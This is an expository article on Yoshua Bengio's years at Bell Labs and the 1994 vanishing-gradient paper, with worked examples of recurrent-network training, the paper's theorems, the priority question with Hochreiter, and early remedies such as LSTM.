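# Yoshua Bengio at Bell Labs and the 1994 paper on vanishing gradients

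## Bengio's route to Bell Labs and his work there, 1988 to 1998

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through adjustable weights, and training means changing the weights until the outputs are right. In 1992 and 1993 Bengio was a postdoctoral researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, in a group that trained neural networks to read handwriting. Around that time he finished a paper with Patrice Simard of Bell Labs and Paolo Frasconi of the University of Florence on why networks that process sequences fail to connect events far apart in time. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994) attributes this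 failure to the "vanishing gradient", a training signal that shrinks exponentially as it travels back through the sequence.

### Recurrent networks and how they learn

Take the sequence 1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, and suppose the task is to report, after the last number, whether the first one was positive or negative. The first number holds the answer and the other three are noise. A recurrent network reads such a sequence step by step and carries an internal state from one step to the next. The state is a set of numbers, and it is the network's only record of earlier inputs. In the smallest possible case the network has one unit, the state x is a single number, and each step computes

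xₜ = tanh(w·xₜ₋₁ + uₜ)

where uₜ is the new input, xₜ₋₁ is the previous state, w is a weight, and tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. With w = 1.25 and a starting state of 0, the four inputs produce the states 0.76, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.72. The final state is still positive, so the answer is right, even though the input that determined it came three steps earlier.

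Suppose the target for "positive" is 0.8, so the final state is 0.08 too low. To reduce that error, gradient descent calculates how much the error would change if each weight went up slightly (these sensitivities together are the gradient). It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many sequences.

A recurrent network uses the same weight w at every step, and an early use of w affects the error only through all the later states. Backpropagation through time handles this by treating the steps as layers of one deep network with shared weights. The forward pass stores every state. The backward pass starts from the final error and, at each step, multiplies the error signal by the rate at which each state changes with the one before it. In the example these factors are 0.60, 0.72 and 0.48, so a signal of −0.08 at the end is roughly −0.016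 when it reaches the first state. Each step contributes to the gradient for w, and the contributions add up to about −0.05. Because the gradient is negative, a larger w would lower the error, and a step size of 0.1 moves w from 1.25 to about 1.255.

A task has a long-term dependency when the right output depends on an input from many steps earlier, as when a network must answer a question about its first input after reading four hundred noisy numbers. A recurrent network can in principle handle such tasks because it can hold a piece of information indefinitely, whereas a network without loops, even one with built-in delays, has access only to a fixed length of the past. But it was difficult to get gradient descent to find weights that retain the information.

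### From McGill to Holmdel

According to Bengio's slides for *A Deep Learning Journey* (2022), his master's thesis at McGill University in Montreal applied Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network whose units switch on and off at random, to speech recognition. He then took up backpropagation and in 1988 went to the Connectionist Summer School, where he met other students and researchers working on neural networks. His doctoral thesis, *Artificial Neural Networks and their Application to Sequence Recognition* (1991), is about recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in continuous speech. It studies ways of training recurrent networks and proposes a new algorithm for a restricted kind of recurrent network.

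The thesis also combined neural networks with hidden Markov models, then a standard tool in speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as observations produced by a series of hidden states, where the probability of each state depends on the previous one. In the hybrid, the network scores short stretches of sound, and the Markov model finds the sequence of phonemes that best fits the scores.

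Bengio encountered the problem in this line of work. He and his colleagues write that in earlier experiments the parameters of recurrent networks had settled on solutions that took short-term dependencies into account but missed long-term ones. They cite a 1992 paper on the hybrid of network and Markov model, which Bengio wrote with the McGill professor Renato De Mori and two others. They add that Michael Mozer reported similar results in 1992, finding that backpropagation was not powerful enough to discover connections across long intervals. The problem was therefore in print at about the time Bengio reached Bell Labs, and the experiments were presumably done earlier.

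Bengio's connection to Bell Labs also came through De Mori, who invited LeCun to give a talk at McGill while LeCun was a postdoc in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalls a "really smart master's student" in the audience whose questions showed that he had thought hard about neural networks. LeCun kept track of Bengio and hired him at Bell Labs after Bengio's doctorate and a first postdoc at MIT. The talk took place between mid-1987, when LeCun moved to Toronto, and October 1988, when he joined Bell Labs, according to the dates he gave Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning*.

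The CV under *Main titles and distinctions* on Yoshua Bengio's website is the best source for his dates. It lists him at MIT from 1991 to 1992, in Michael Jordan's group in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and at Bell Labs from 1992 to 1993, in "Larry Jackel and Yann LeCun's group". He joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993. The biography printed with the 1994 paper also lists one postdoctoral year at MIT and one at Bell Labs, and Bengio said in an interview with David Beyer that MIT came first.

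Informal recollections can mislead about the dates and order of Bengio's positions. Bengio has sometimes named Bell Labs before MIT, and LeCun speaks of him as still collaborating "at Bell Labs in the mid to late '90s". LeCun's remark is explained by a CV at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, which lists him as a Bell Labs researcher in 1992–93 and adds that the collaboration continued until 1997.

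### Reading handwriting and cheques

Jackel headed the group, whose official name was the Adaptive Systems Research Department, according to Simard's biography in the 1994 paper. When LeCun arrived in 1988, the group already had about 7,000 images of handwritten zip-code digits, a large collection for the time. Within two months he had beaten all earlier results on it with a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can detect a stroke or a corner wherever it falls. Product groups elsewhere in Bell Labs noticed these results, and the researchers began working with them on machines to read forms, zip codes and the amounts on cheques.

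Researchers in the department worked on different problems. Simard devised a way to train a network so that its output stays the same when a character is slightly rotated or shifted. Vladimir Vapnik and others developed support vector machines, a rival method with a tidier theory, which by LeCun's account helped push neural networks out of fashion later in the decade. Léon Bottou had written a neural network simulator with LeCun in France before either of them came to New Jersey. The Mila CV lists Simard, Vapnik, LeCun and Bottou as Bengio's collaborators, along with Patrick Haffner, Isabelle Guyon and John Denker.

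Bengio's main project at Bell Labs seems to have been a recogniser for whole words written with a pen on a digital surface. Bengio, LeCun and Henderson presented it in *Globally Trained Handwritten Word Recognizer using Spatial Representation, Convolutional Neural Networks* at the 1993 NIPS conference, the main annual meeting for neural network research. The system first straightens and scales the word by fitting four curves to it, which follow the tops of tall letters, the tops of small letters, the baseline and the bottoms of descending letters. It then turns the pen's path into a coarse image in which each cell also records the stroke's direction and curvature. A convolutional network scores possible characters, and a hidden Markov model assembles the most likely word, with or without a dictionary.

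The hard part is that nobody knows in advance where one letter stops and the next begins. Bengio and his co-authors tried two answers. One version makes many candidate cuts and runs the network on each piece. The other sweeps the network across the whole word and leaves the segmentation to the Markov model. In both versions they trained the network and the Markov model together on a single measure of error for the whole word. With 3,500 training words and a test on 881 lower-case words by other writers, word errors changed as follows:

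| Version | Dictionary | Letter-level training only | After word-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate cuts first | none | 22.5% | 17% |
| Candidate cuts first | 25,461 words | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Network swept over whole word | none | 38% | 26% |

The design clearly draws on Bengio's earlier speech work, and the paper cites the 1992 hybrid as a precedent for training the two parts jointly. He seems to have brought this idea to Holmdel and found convolutional networks there. In the word recogniser, the network handles local shape and the Markov model handles long-range structure, so no recurrent network has to store information. The system thus avoids the problem that Bengio was studying with Simard and Frasconi in the same period, which is the subject of the 1994 paper.

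### The tie after 1993

Bengio kept his ties to Bell Labs after he moved to Montreal. Both the word-recogniser paper and the 1994 paper list him at the university and at AT&T Bell Labs. In 1997 LeCun, Bottou and Bengio described the group's cheque reader in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, gave the full account and drew together most of a decade's work. LeCun has said that the technical work was essentially complete in 1996 and that the writing took two more years.

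Half of that paper is about recognising single characters. Its convolutional network, LeNet-5, misread 0.95% of 10,000 handwritten test digits after training on 60,000, and 0.8% after 540,000 artificially distorted copies were added to the training set. On the same test digits, a simple linear classifier misread 12%, and a method that matched each image to its nearest neighbours in the training set misread 5%.

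The other half is about systems with many parts. Engineers usually built and tuned each part separately and then adjusted the whole system by hand, which LeCun and colleagues call tedious and almost certainly suboptimal. Their alternative, the graph transformer network, passes graphs from part to part. Each arc in a graph stands for a hypothesis, such as that a certain piece of ink is a 3. The arc has a penalty, which is higher when the hypothesis looks poor. A path through the graph is one complete reading, and its score is the sum of its penalties.

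The first part of the cheque reader proposes rectangles on the cheque that might contain the amount. The second cuts the ink in each rectangle into possible characters, and LeNet-5 scores each piece against 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class. Another part discards strings that could not be sums of money, and the last picks the path with the lowest total penalty. The system is trained on a single error at the end, which compares the score of the correct amount with the scores of all possible readings. Because the penalties are smooth functions of the system's parameters, gradients from this error can pass back through the chain as far as the part that cuts up the ink. Training therefore requires only whole cheques labelled with the correct amount.

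Banks considered a cheque-reading machine worth buying if it read half of all cheques with less than 1% errors and passed the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. The figures for its predecessor were 68%, 1% and 31%. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque readers, and several US banks had been using it since June 1996. The volume it handled is unclear, because the paper's abstract and results section give it as millions of cheques a day, while the introduction gives it as millions a month.

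Training the system as a whole contributed little to the cheque result, as Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge in the 1998 paper, because only a small subset of the parameters went through that stage. They attribute the result to a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and the ease of adjusting the system. Their better evidence for whole-system training comes from the pen-based word recogniser, for which they give the same error rates that Bengio, LeCun and Henderson had reported in 1993. The recogniser is probably Bengio's most visible contribution to the 1998 paper.

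AT&T broke itself up in 1996. The development group that had built the character recognition engines went to another company, the project dissolved, and LeCun turned to image compression.

### Where the 1994 paper came from

The timing of the 1994 paper supports treating it as Bell Labs work, though the answer depends on the criteria used. The journal received the manuscript on 21 April 1993, during Bengio's year at Holmdel and some months before he took up his post in Montreal. A shorter version, by Bengio, Frasconi and Simard in that order, was an invited paper at an IEEE neural network conference in San Francisco the same year. The authors revised the journal text in December 1993, when Bengio was in Montreal, and it came out in March 1994.

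Simard was on the Bell Labs staff, and some of the paper's techniques also came from there. The paper tests several alternatives to ordinary gradient descent. One adapts an earlier method by Sue Becker and LeCun that sets a separate step size for each weight. The idea for the adaptation came from discussions with Bottou, according to a footnote.

Other parts of the paper came from elsewhere. The observation that started it came from Bengio's speech work, as did his first contacts with Italy. Marco Gori, a regular co-author of Frasconi's, had published a training algorithm for recurrent networks with Bengio and De Mori in 1989. The paper's basic example, a single self-connected unit that can store one bit, rests on results by Frasconi, Gori and others. Frasconi was a visiting scholar at MIT in 1992, in the department where Bengio did his first postdoc, so he and Bengio very likely began or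 deepened their collaboration there. Bengio has said that he discovered the issues with long-term dependencies during his postdocs at "AT&T, Bell Labs and MIT", without distinguishing between the two postdocs.

The paper's subject was also some way from the department's main work. None of the experiments involves handwriting or cheques. They use small artificial tasks in which the researchers could lengthen the gap between input and answer at will. Bengio and Frasconi also continued their collaboration without Bell Labs. Their *Credit Assignment through Time* (1993), written without Simard, takes up the same problem and compares further alternatives to backpropagation. This evidence suggests that Bengio brought the question from Montreal, then found one of his two co-authors and completed the paper at Bell Labs.

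## Why storing information makes gradients vanish: the argument of the 1994 paper

Bengio and colleagues set three requirements for a recurrent network to learn long-term dependencies. It must store information for any length of time, resist noise (input variation that is irrelevant to the correct output), and be trainable in reasonable time. They argue that a network that meets the first two requirements fails the third once the sequences are long enough, because the mechanism that protects stored information from noise also shrinks the gradients used for training. Sepp Hochreiter had already analysed vanishing gradients in a 1991 thesis, so the main addition in 1994 was the link to reliable storage.

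### One bit and one neuron

They devised a minimal task that a network can solve only if it meets all three requirements. The network reads a sequence of T numbers, then assigns it to one of two classes. Only the first L numbers carry information about the class, and the rest are random noise with mean zero. L stays fixed as T grows.

A network could solve this in two parts, one that works out the class from the first L inputs and one that holds the answer until the end. Holding a bit of information in the state for an arbitrary time despite noise is "latching". Bengio and his co-authors tested only the latching part, in the form of a single neuron connected to itself:

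aₜ = w·tanh(aₜ₋₁) + hₜ

This is the one-unit network from the earlier example, except that the state aₜ is now the number that goes into tanh. The input is hₜ and the output is tanh(aₜ). Instead of training a first part to compute the first L inputs, gradient descent adjusted those inputs directly, with separate values for each class. The target for the final output was 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. This is easier than the real problem, where another module would have to compute those inputs with weights trained on the same error signal. If gradient descent cannot find good values for three free inputs, it cannot train a module to produce them.

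When w is above 1, the neuron has two resting states, one positive and one negative, so the sign of its state can store the bit. When w is 1 or less, the state drifts back to zero and the bit is lost. A good solution therefore has w above 1, with first inputs that are strongly positive for one class and strongly negative for the other.

In the first experiment, L was 3 and T was 20, and the researchers made 18 runs for each pair of initial weight and noise variance. Gradient descent rarely converged when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small. When they then fixed the noise variance at 0.2 and the initial weight at 1.25, convergence became extremely difficult as T grew.

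### The trade-off in numbers

A resting state of the neuron satisfies a = w·tanh(a). Near this state, each time step multiplies a small change in a by w·(1 − tanh²(a)), and backpropagation through time multiplies the training signal by the same factor for each step back.

The neuron's resistance to noise also depends on w. A steady input of the opposite sign pulls the resting state towards zero. If the input is stronger than a critical value, h*, that resting state no longer exists and the neuron's state changes sign. The figures below follow from the equation and do not appear in the paper.

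| | w = 1.25 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive resting state | 0.89 | 1.92 |
| Critical opposing input h* | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Factor on the gradient per step back | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Gradient left after 20 steps | about 7 in 100,000 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |

Raising w from 1.25 to 2 makes the neuron almost seven times as resistant to opposing input, but it also weakens the 20-step signal by a further factor of more than 200 billion. Both effects occur because the tanh curve is nearly flat far from zero, so a disturbance to the state has little effect on the next state. The training signal measures the effect of small disturbances like these, so it shrinks too.

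Near zero, the gradient grows instead of shrinking. The factor at zero is w itself, so if the state stayed there for 20 steps with w = 1.25, the gradient would grow about 87-fold. This is called an exploding gradient. But a neuron at zero stores no information, because the slightest noise determines which way its state moves.

Bengio and colleagues describe the second experiment as learning only the inputs, so w apparently stayed at 1.25. Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a typical size of about 0.45, more than five times the critical input at that weight, so a run of opposing noise could erase the bit regardless of the first three inputs. The failures at large T therefore probably occurred both because the neuron could not hold the answer and because the gradient was too weak to train the inputs. The first experiment, where w could grow, is less affected by this problem, but it did not vary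 T. The general proof is stronger evidence and does not depend on either experiment.

### Attractors and the general proof

In the general case the state is a list of numbers, and each step computes

aₜ = M(aₜ₋₁) + uₜ

where M is a smooth function and uₜ is the input. The single factor from the one-neuron case becomes a Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state at one step changes the state at the next. The norm of this matrix is the most by which it can stretch any small change.

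An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which the network returns after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the network reaches the attractor without further input. A network can store a bit by keeping its state in one basin for "yes" and in another for "no".

The proof concerns hyperbolic attractors, where every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is below 1 in absolute value. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) If the attractor is a single resting state, small disturbances therefore die out exponentially.

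The basin contains a smaller region that Bengio and his co-authors call the reduced attracting set. There the eigenvalues stay below 1 for one undisturbed step or any number combined. In the neuron with w = 1.25, the basin of the positive attractor contains every state above 0, but the reduced attracting set starts at about 0.48, where the factor per step falls to 1. A network is "robustly latched" when its state is in this set, and it stays latched as long as the inputs do not push the state out.

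Theorem 1 covers regions where the norm of the Jacobian is above 1. For any state in such a region, there is a nearby state such that one step moves the two further apart. Small errors can therefore grow until the state crosses into the wrong basin. The paper describes this growth as exponential, although the theorem covers only a single step. Without input, any state in the basin eventually reaches the safer region, but the longer this takes, the greater the risk from noise. In the example neuron, a state of 0.1 needs eight undisturbed steps to pass 0.48, and noise can reverse its sign on the way.

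Theorem 3 shows that limited noise is harmless closer to the attractor. It builds on Theorem 2, a standard result that a function brings states closer together where the norm of its Jacobian is below 1. Suppose the norm is at most λ < 1 everywhere within a distance d of the path the network would follow without noise. If the noise at each step is smaller than (1 − λ)d, the state stays within d of that path, because each step shrinks the existing deviation to at most λd and the new noise adds less than (1 − λ)d. For the neuron with w = 1.25 and d = 0.2, λ is about 0.8, so the theorem guarantees that noise of up to about 0.04 per step is harmless.

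Theorem 4 gives the cost. By the chain rule, the derivative of the present state with respect to the initial state is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps in between:

∂aₜ/∂a₀ = M′(aₜ₋₁) · M′(aₜ₋₂) · … · M′(a₀)

If the norm of each factor is at most some λ < 1, the norm of the product of t factors is at most λᵗ, which goes to zero exponentially as t grows. A smaller λ lets the network tolerate more noise but makes the gradient vanish faster.

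In the appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider one exception, a state that stays exactly on the boundary between two basins. An infinitesimal change can then decide the outcome, so the effect of the initial state does not fade. They think this will rarely happen, because every input would have to take one of the few values that keep the state on the boundary.

### How the weights are affected

Training changes weights, so the vanishing derivative matters through its effect on the weight gradient. If Cₜ is the error at step t and W stands for the weights, then

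∂Cₜ/∂W = Σₖ≤ₜ (∂Cₜ/∂aₜ) · (∂aₜ/∂aₖ) · (∂aₖ/∂W)

Each term is the contribution of the weights as used at step k. The last factor is their immediate effect on the state at that step, the middle factor carries this effect forward to step t, and the first factor turns it into a change in the error. When the network has latched, the middle factor is tiny for early steps.

If all steps had the same immediate effect in the neuron with w = 1.25, the last five of 20 steps would supply about 91% of the gradient. The first three, which hold all the information about the class, would supply about 0.02%. The total gradient can still be large, but it mainly reflects recent inputs. This fits what Bengio had seen in his speech work.

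The gradient also doesn't indicate when a larger change might help. If the neuron is resting at 0.89, lowering its state by 0.01 changes the state 20 steps later by less than one part in a million, but lowering it by 1 moves it into the other basin and reverses the answer. The task might require a weight change that produces this jump, but gradient descent is based only on the effect of very small changes.

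The paper illustrates the consequence with two connected subsystems. Subsystem A detects an event at the start of a sequence, and subsystem B has to store the result until a distant step T, when the error is calculated from B's output. Before B has learned to store anything, A's early output has almost no influence on the final error, so A receives almost no gradient. Once B stores the result reliably, the gradient it sends back points in the right direction but vanishes before it reaches A. A is therefore hard to train both before and after B learns to store the result.

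In a larger network, only some units may latch while others respond freely to new input. The appendix extends the theorems to this case. Training can then make progress on the free part of the state, but the part that holds the bit still contributes little to the gradient, so training does little to adjust the weights that determine what to detect and store.

In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio later traced a similar difficulty in hidden Markov models to "too many products". In such a model, a product of transition-probability matrices links an early state to a late one. Unless the transitions are nearly deterministic, the late state becomes almost independent of the early one as the number of steps grows.

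### Eigenvalues and norms

The proof of Theorem 4 has a gap in its definitions. The reduced attracting set is defined by eigenvalues, but the argument needs a limit on norms. For a single neuron the two agree, because the Jacobian is just one number. For larger networks they can differ greatly. Take these two matrices:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Matrix A doubles the second number in the state, moves it to first place and discards the old first number. Matrix B doubles the first number, moves it to second place and discards the old second number. Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice in a row gives zero. But the product AB is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which has an eigenvalue of 4. If the Jacobians alternate between A and B, the signal along one direction quadruples every two steps and is about a million times larger after 20 steps.

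The definition of the reduced attracting set covers several steps combined, but only along the path that the network follows without input. Inputs shift the state to other points, so the product in Theorem 4 mixes Jacobians from different paths. Limiting the eigenvalues along each input-free path does not bound this product.

If the norms of the matrices all stay below a fixed limit less than 1, their product must shrink toward zero, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. A and B don't meet this condition, since each has a norm of 2. The limit must be the same for all steps because infinitely many factors below 1 can have a product above zero if they approach 1 quickly enough. Bengio and Frasconi came close to this condition in their companion paper, where they restated the theorem with |M′| < 1 at each step.

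The same slip appeared in later work. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio gave a condition for vanishing gradients in terms of the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, although their proof used its norm. The published version (2013) uses the largest singular value, which is the norm, and a single limit below 1 for all steps. In his 2022 slides, Bengio returned to eigenvalues, stating that a product of T matrices, each with a spectral radius (largest absolute eigenvalue) below 1, has a spectral radius that shrinks to zero exponentially. This is true of one matrix multiplied by itself, but it can fail when the matrices differ, as A and B show.

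The main conclusion still holds in the most important case, when the network is close to a stable resting state. There, all the Jacobians are nearly the same matrix, and one can choose a measure of distance under which their norms are all below 1. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz proved a related result in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) by working with the whole product of Jacobians. They showed that the derivative of a late state with respect to the first state vanishes exponentially whenever a recurrent network converges to a stable resting state or a stable repeating cycle.

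The condition that Pascanu and his co-authors published also differs in scope from the 1994 theorem. It guarantees that gradients vanish in a tanh network if the largest singular value of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1. Without input, such a network settles into a single resting state, so it cannot latch a bit. The neuron with w = 1.25 does not meet the condition, but its gradient still vanishes because tanh flattens out. The 1994 argument thus applies to networks that can store information, which are the ones that matter for long-term dependencies.

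### Limits of the result

Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as the gap between input and output grows, not that recurrent networks are impossible to train on long sequences. They then compared six training methods on small tasks. They also noted that a designer can build knowledge of the task into the connections or the initial weights. Another remedy is to start with short sequences. On the latching task, this quickly brings the weights into the right region, and the same solution then works for longer sequences, but many real problems have no short version.

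A more serious restriction is that the theorems treat all input that arrives after the bit is stored as noise of limited size. Pascanu and colleagues object that real inputs are supposed to drive the network, sometimes by pushing it from one basin into another. The 1994 paper covers part of this case by arguing that the result still holds when the state jumps quickly between hyperbolic attractors and otherwise stays near one of them. The argument applies less well to networks whose state rarely settles near any attractor.

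Bengio and his coauthors also left open the case of chaotic attractors, where the state stays within limits but never repeats, and tiny differences grow exponentially. They expected the same dilemma there, with either vanishing gradients or sensitivity to noise. Mikhaeil and colleagues showed that gradients on a chaotic attractor almost always explode. How fast small differences grow and how large the gradient becomes depend on the same product of Jacobians, so chaotic networks are sensitive to noise rather than prone to vanishing gradients.

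They also identified a case between exponential vanishing and exponential instability. When the state combines several oscillations that never quite line up, the product of Jacobians may grow or shrink, but not exponentially. A simpler borderline case is a unit with no tanh and a self-connection of exactly 1. It passes the training signal back unchanged, but it also adds up all the noise it receives. With a noise variance of 0.2 per step, the accumulated variance after 20 steps is 4, enough to obscure a stored value of 1.

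Backpropagation through time already treats a recurrent network as a deep one, so Bengio and colleagues briefly suggested in the paper's conclusion that gradients might also vanish in deep feedforward networks (those without loops). In these networks, the signal passes back through many layers instead of many time steps.

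## What was tried against vanishing gradients, 1991 to 2026

### Who found the problem first

Sepp Hochreiter, a diploma student of Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Technical University of Munich, analysed the vanishing error signal almost two years before Bengio and colleagues submitted their manuscript. He handed in his German-language thesis on 15 June 1991, according to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) outlines the thesis's argument in English.

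Backpropagation through time sends an error back along every path through the network. Over q steps, each path multiplies it by

f′₁w₁ · f′₂w₂ · … · f′_q w_q

where each w is the weight of a connection on the path and each f′ is the slope of a unit's activation function. The error vanishes if all these factors are below 1 in size and explodes if all are above 1. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, has a slope of at most 0.25, so any weight below 4 gives a factor below 1. Very large weights don't help, because the curve flattens faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, since it scales up recent and distant contributions alike.

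Hochreiter analyzed the same product of derivatives that Bengio and colleagues studied. His analysis gives explicit limits on the weights, but leaves open whether a network could store information while the factors in that product stay close to 1. The 1994 paper ruled this out for networks that latch a bit in a hyperbolic attractor.

The 1994 paper does not cite Hochreiter, whose thesis was easy to miss outside Germany. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber accept that the paper's analysis was independent but call it "essentially identical" to Hochreiter's. That description fits the analysis of the product of derivatives but not the argument about storage. Bengio acknowledged Hochreiter's priority in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999), which states that Hochreiter was the first to show the exponential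 decay. The three then wrote a chapter on the subject with Frasconi, *Gradient flow in recurrent nets* (Hochreiter et al., 2001).

Later sources differ on who deserves credit. The abstract of the 2013 paper by Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio cites only the 1994 paper for both vanishing and exploding gradients. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes two independent discoveries. Schmidhuber, speaking to Serious Science, credits "my first student ever", Hochreiter, and does not mention Bengio in that passage. The dates support crediting Hochreiter with identifying the decay, and Bengio, Simard and Frasconi with showing that it conflicts with reliable storage.

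### Six training methods on three small tasks

In 1994 Bengio and colleagues compared ordinary backpropagation with five alternatives. All six started from the same random weights, between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on the same sequences. Sequence lengths ranged from T/2 to T, so the methods could not learn the solution from short examples.

They used three tasks. Latch is the one-neuron task from the previous section, and its three adjustable numbers are the weight w and one initial input for each class. In 2-Sequence, a network with five units and 25 weights has to recognise which of two patterns opened the sequence and remember it. In Parity, a network with two units and seven parameters reads a string of 1s and −1s and has to determine whether the number of 1s was odd.

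Simulated annealing and multi-grid random search both train a network without using gradients. Simulated annealing makes random changes to the parameters and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less and less often as training goes on. Multi-grid random search tries random points in a box around the best point so far, moves only when it finds a better one, and then shrinks the box.

The pseudo-Newton method uses gradients, but it makes larger changes to weights along which the error surface is flat. A time-weighted version scales these changes separately for each time step at which a weight acts, which boosts the small contributions from early time steps.

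Discrete error propagation replaces tanh with a hard threshold that outputs −1 or 1. A threshold has no useful slope, so the backward pass sends either −2 or +2, chosen at random so that the average equals the true signal. For instance, a signal of 0.5 has a 62.5% chance of becoming +2. The signal passing around a self-connected unit becomes noisy but does not fade.

Simulated annealing did well on all three tasks, but it took about ten times as long as the other methods. Discrete error propagation was the only other method to solve Parity, and it did reasonably well on the other two. Multi-grid search failed on Parity, probably because it got stuck in local minima. Backpropagation and both pseudo-Newton methods got worse as the sequences grew longer, which fits the theory. Bengio and colleagues called the results "very preliminary", and success with 25 parameters is weak evidence that random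 search would work on networks with thousands.

### Solving the tasks by guessing

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that some of these tasks were too easy to be useful tests. Their guessing procedure draws all weights at random between −100 and 100, tries the network on 100 training sequences, and starts again unless it classifies every sequence correctly. They report in the LSTM paper that guessing beat the 1994 methods on 2-Sequence and a variant of Parity. The figures below come from the later chapter by Schmidhuber and colleagues.

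| Task | Best of the six methods in 1994 | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Latch | 1,600 sequences | 6 |
| 2-Sequence, one opening number | no figure | 718 |
| 2-Sequence, three opening numbers | 6,400 sequences, 6% error | about 68,000 |
| Parity, clean inputs | 810,000 sequences, no error (annealing); 54,000, 5% error (discrete) | 2,906 |
| Parity, noisy inputs | similar to clean inputs | 41,400 |

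The guessed networks also had to handle sequences of 500 to 600 steps, whereas the 1994 sequences had at most 100 steps for 2-Sequence and 50 for Parity. The counts are not strictly comparable, because testing one guess can take up to 100 sequences.

The objection holds for Latch and clean Parity, but for 2-Sequence it depends on the version. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber first used a single opening number, 1 or −1, whereas the 1994 experiments used random patterns of three numbers, according to the 1999 chapter. With those patterns, guessing did worse than the best 1994 method. Bengio had warned Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1996 that other inputs and kinds of noise could make guessing harder, and they printed the warning in a footnote.

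The range from which the weights are guessed also matters. In Latch, when the weights can be as large as 100, getting three signs right is almost enough to solve the task. The 1994 networks started with weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and no guess from that range could have solved it, because w has to be above 1.

The success of guessing therefore weakens the case for using the tasks to rank new algorithms, but if anything it supports the 1994 theory, because gradient descent failed to find good weights even though they were plentiful.

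Bengio and Frasconi tried training a network without gradient descent. Their network is always in one of a fixed number of discrete states, and training alternates between estimating those states and refitting the network to them. On Parity with 250 to 500 steps, it reached 12% error after about 3,400 trials, and with noisy inputs it was much faster than guessing. But a task that requires remembering an exact real number would need far too many states.

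### The LSTM cell

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps gradient descent and changes the network instead. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built it around a cell with the state s and the output y:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + iₜ·g(zₜ)

yₜ = oₜ·h(sₜ)

Here zₜ is the weighted input to the cell, and g and h are S-shaped functions. The input gate iₜ controls what enters the cell, and the output gate oₜ controls when the cell's contents reach the rest of the network. Both gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step.

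The cell carries its old state forward unchanged, so the derivative of sₜ with respect to sₜ₋₁ is 1, and an error inside the cell can travel back any number of steps without shrinking or growing. To guarantee this, the original training algorithm discards any error that leaves the cell through its gates or inputs, after using it to adjust the weights there.

The state of the 1994 neuron contracts back towards an attractor after a disturbance. The LSTM gives up this premise, so a disturbance that enters its cell stays there. The input gate protects the cell. With a noise variance of 0.2 per step, holding the gate at 0.01 cuts the variance accumulated over 1,000 steps from 200 to 0.02 (ignoring the squashing by g). The network has to learn when to close the gate. One way is to feed the cell's output back to its own input gate, so that the gate closes when the cell is full.

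In one experiment, the LSTM learned to remember a symbol while reading at least 1,000 random ones, after an average of 49,000 training sequences. On a simpler task, an ordinary recurrent network succeeded in up to 78% of runs with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. The LSTM also learned to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 1,000. Guessing the weights could not solve this task in reasonable time because they have to be precise.

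Constant error flow did not solve every long task. The LSTM failed on 500-step Parity, which can be solved by guessing a network's weights at random. Remembering only some of the inputs does not reduce the error on Parity, so partial progress provides no signal for gradient descent. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare the LSTM on this task to a feedforward network that sees all 500 inputs at once.

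The version of LSTM in common use has a third gate, which Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added in *Learning to Forget* (2000). The gate multiplies the old state by a number fₜ between 0 and 1, so the cell can clear itself. This brings back some of the decay. With fₜ fixed at 0.99, only about 0.004% of the signal is left after 1,000 steps.

### Slower units and clipped gradients

El Hihi and Bengio kept the contraction but reduced the number of steps over which it acts. In their 1995 networks, some units respond quickly and others are connected through longer delays. In the neuron with w = 1.25, a signal that could jump five steps at a time would keep about 15% of its strength over 20 steps, instead of 0.007%.

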